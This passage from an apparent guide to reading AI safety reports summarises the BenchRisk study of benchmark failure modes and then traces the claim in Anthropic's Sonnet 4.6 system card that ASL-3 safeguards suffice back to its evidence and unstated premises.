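Readers also make mistakes, and benchmark designers often do little to prevent them. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, calculates the risk of each failure by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, and lowers that risk if the benchmark has precautions against it. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24.

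All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas. Several of the failures correspond to common misreadings of safety reports:

- Taking a benchmark's name at face value. In 16 of the 26, the designers had done nothing about a task so broadly defined that the questions couldn't reasonably cover it.
- Treating a small lead as real, when the scores come without any measure of uncertainty.
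- Misunderstanding a chart. Only one benchmark, AILuminate, earned credit for studying with potential users how to present its results.
- Trusting an old test. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well a benchmark will stay reliable, the science test GPQA scored 5 and the bias test BBQ scored 0, largely because their questions are public.
- Comparing scores from different budgets. OpenAI scored 88% on a version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI with a vast computing budget. McGregor and colleagues put the comparable figure at 53%.

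BenchRisk's scores depend on expert judgement. When five of the researchers separately checked BBQ for 196 possible precautions, all five agreed on 117. AILuminate, which got the highest overall score, shares at least one author with BenchRisk. A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark's results are wrong, and many of the designers never meant their tests to guide such decisions.

A reader with limited time can start with the strongest claim in a report, trace it to a result and then name the missing premises. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose relevant parts Samadi sets out, is a good example to practise on. Its main claim about weapons is that "ASL-3" safeguards are appropriate. Anthropic designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.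 The claim is a decision about safeguards, and if anything it implies that the model could be harmful.

The results behind the claim come from automated biology tests. Sonnet 4.6 scored above the ASL-3 thresholds on all three tests for that level, though no higher than earlier models. It scored below the threshold on a test for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic ran no uplift trials and no sessions where experts tried to draw out dangerous help, because it didn't consider Sonnet 4.6 notably more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released shortly before.

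The claim about Sonnet 4.6 still depends on at least three premises: that automated scores track how much help a person would get, that the ASL-3 safeguards work as well on this model as on the others, and that Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 correctly. Because the claim compares Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6, any mistake about Opus 4.6's abilities carries over to Sonnet 4.6. The evidence on Opus 4.6 is therefore the next thing for a reader to check.
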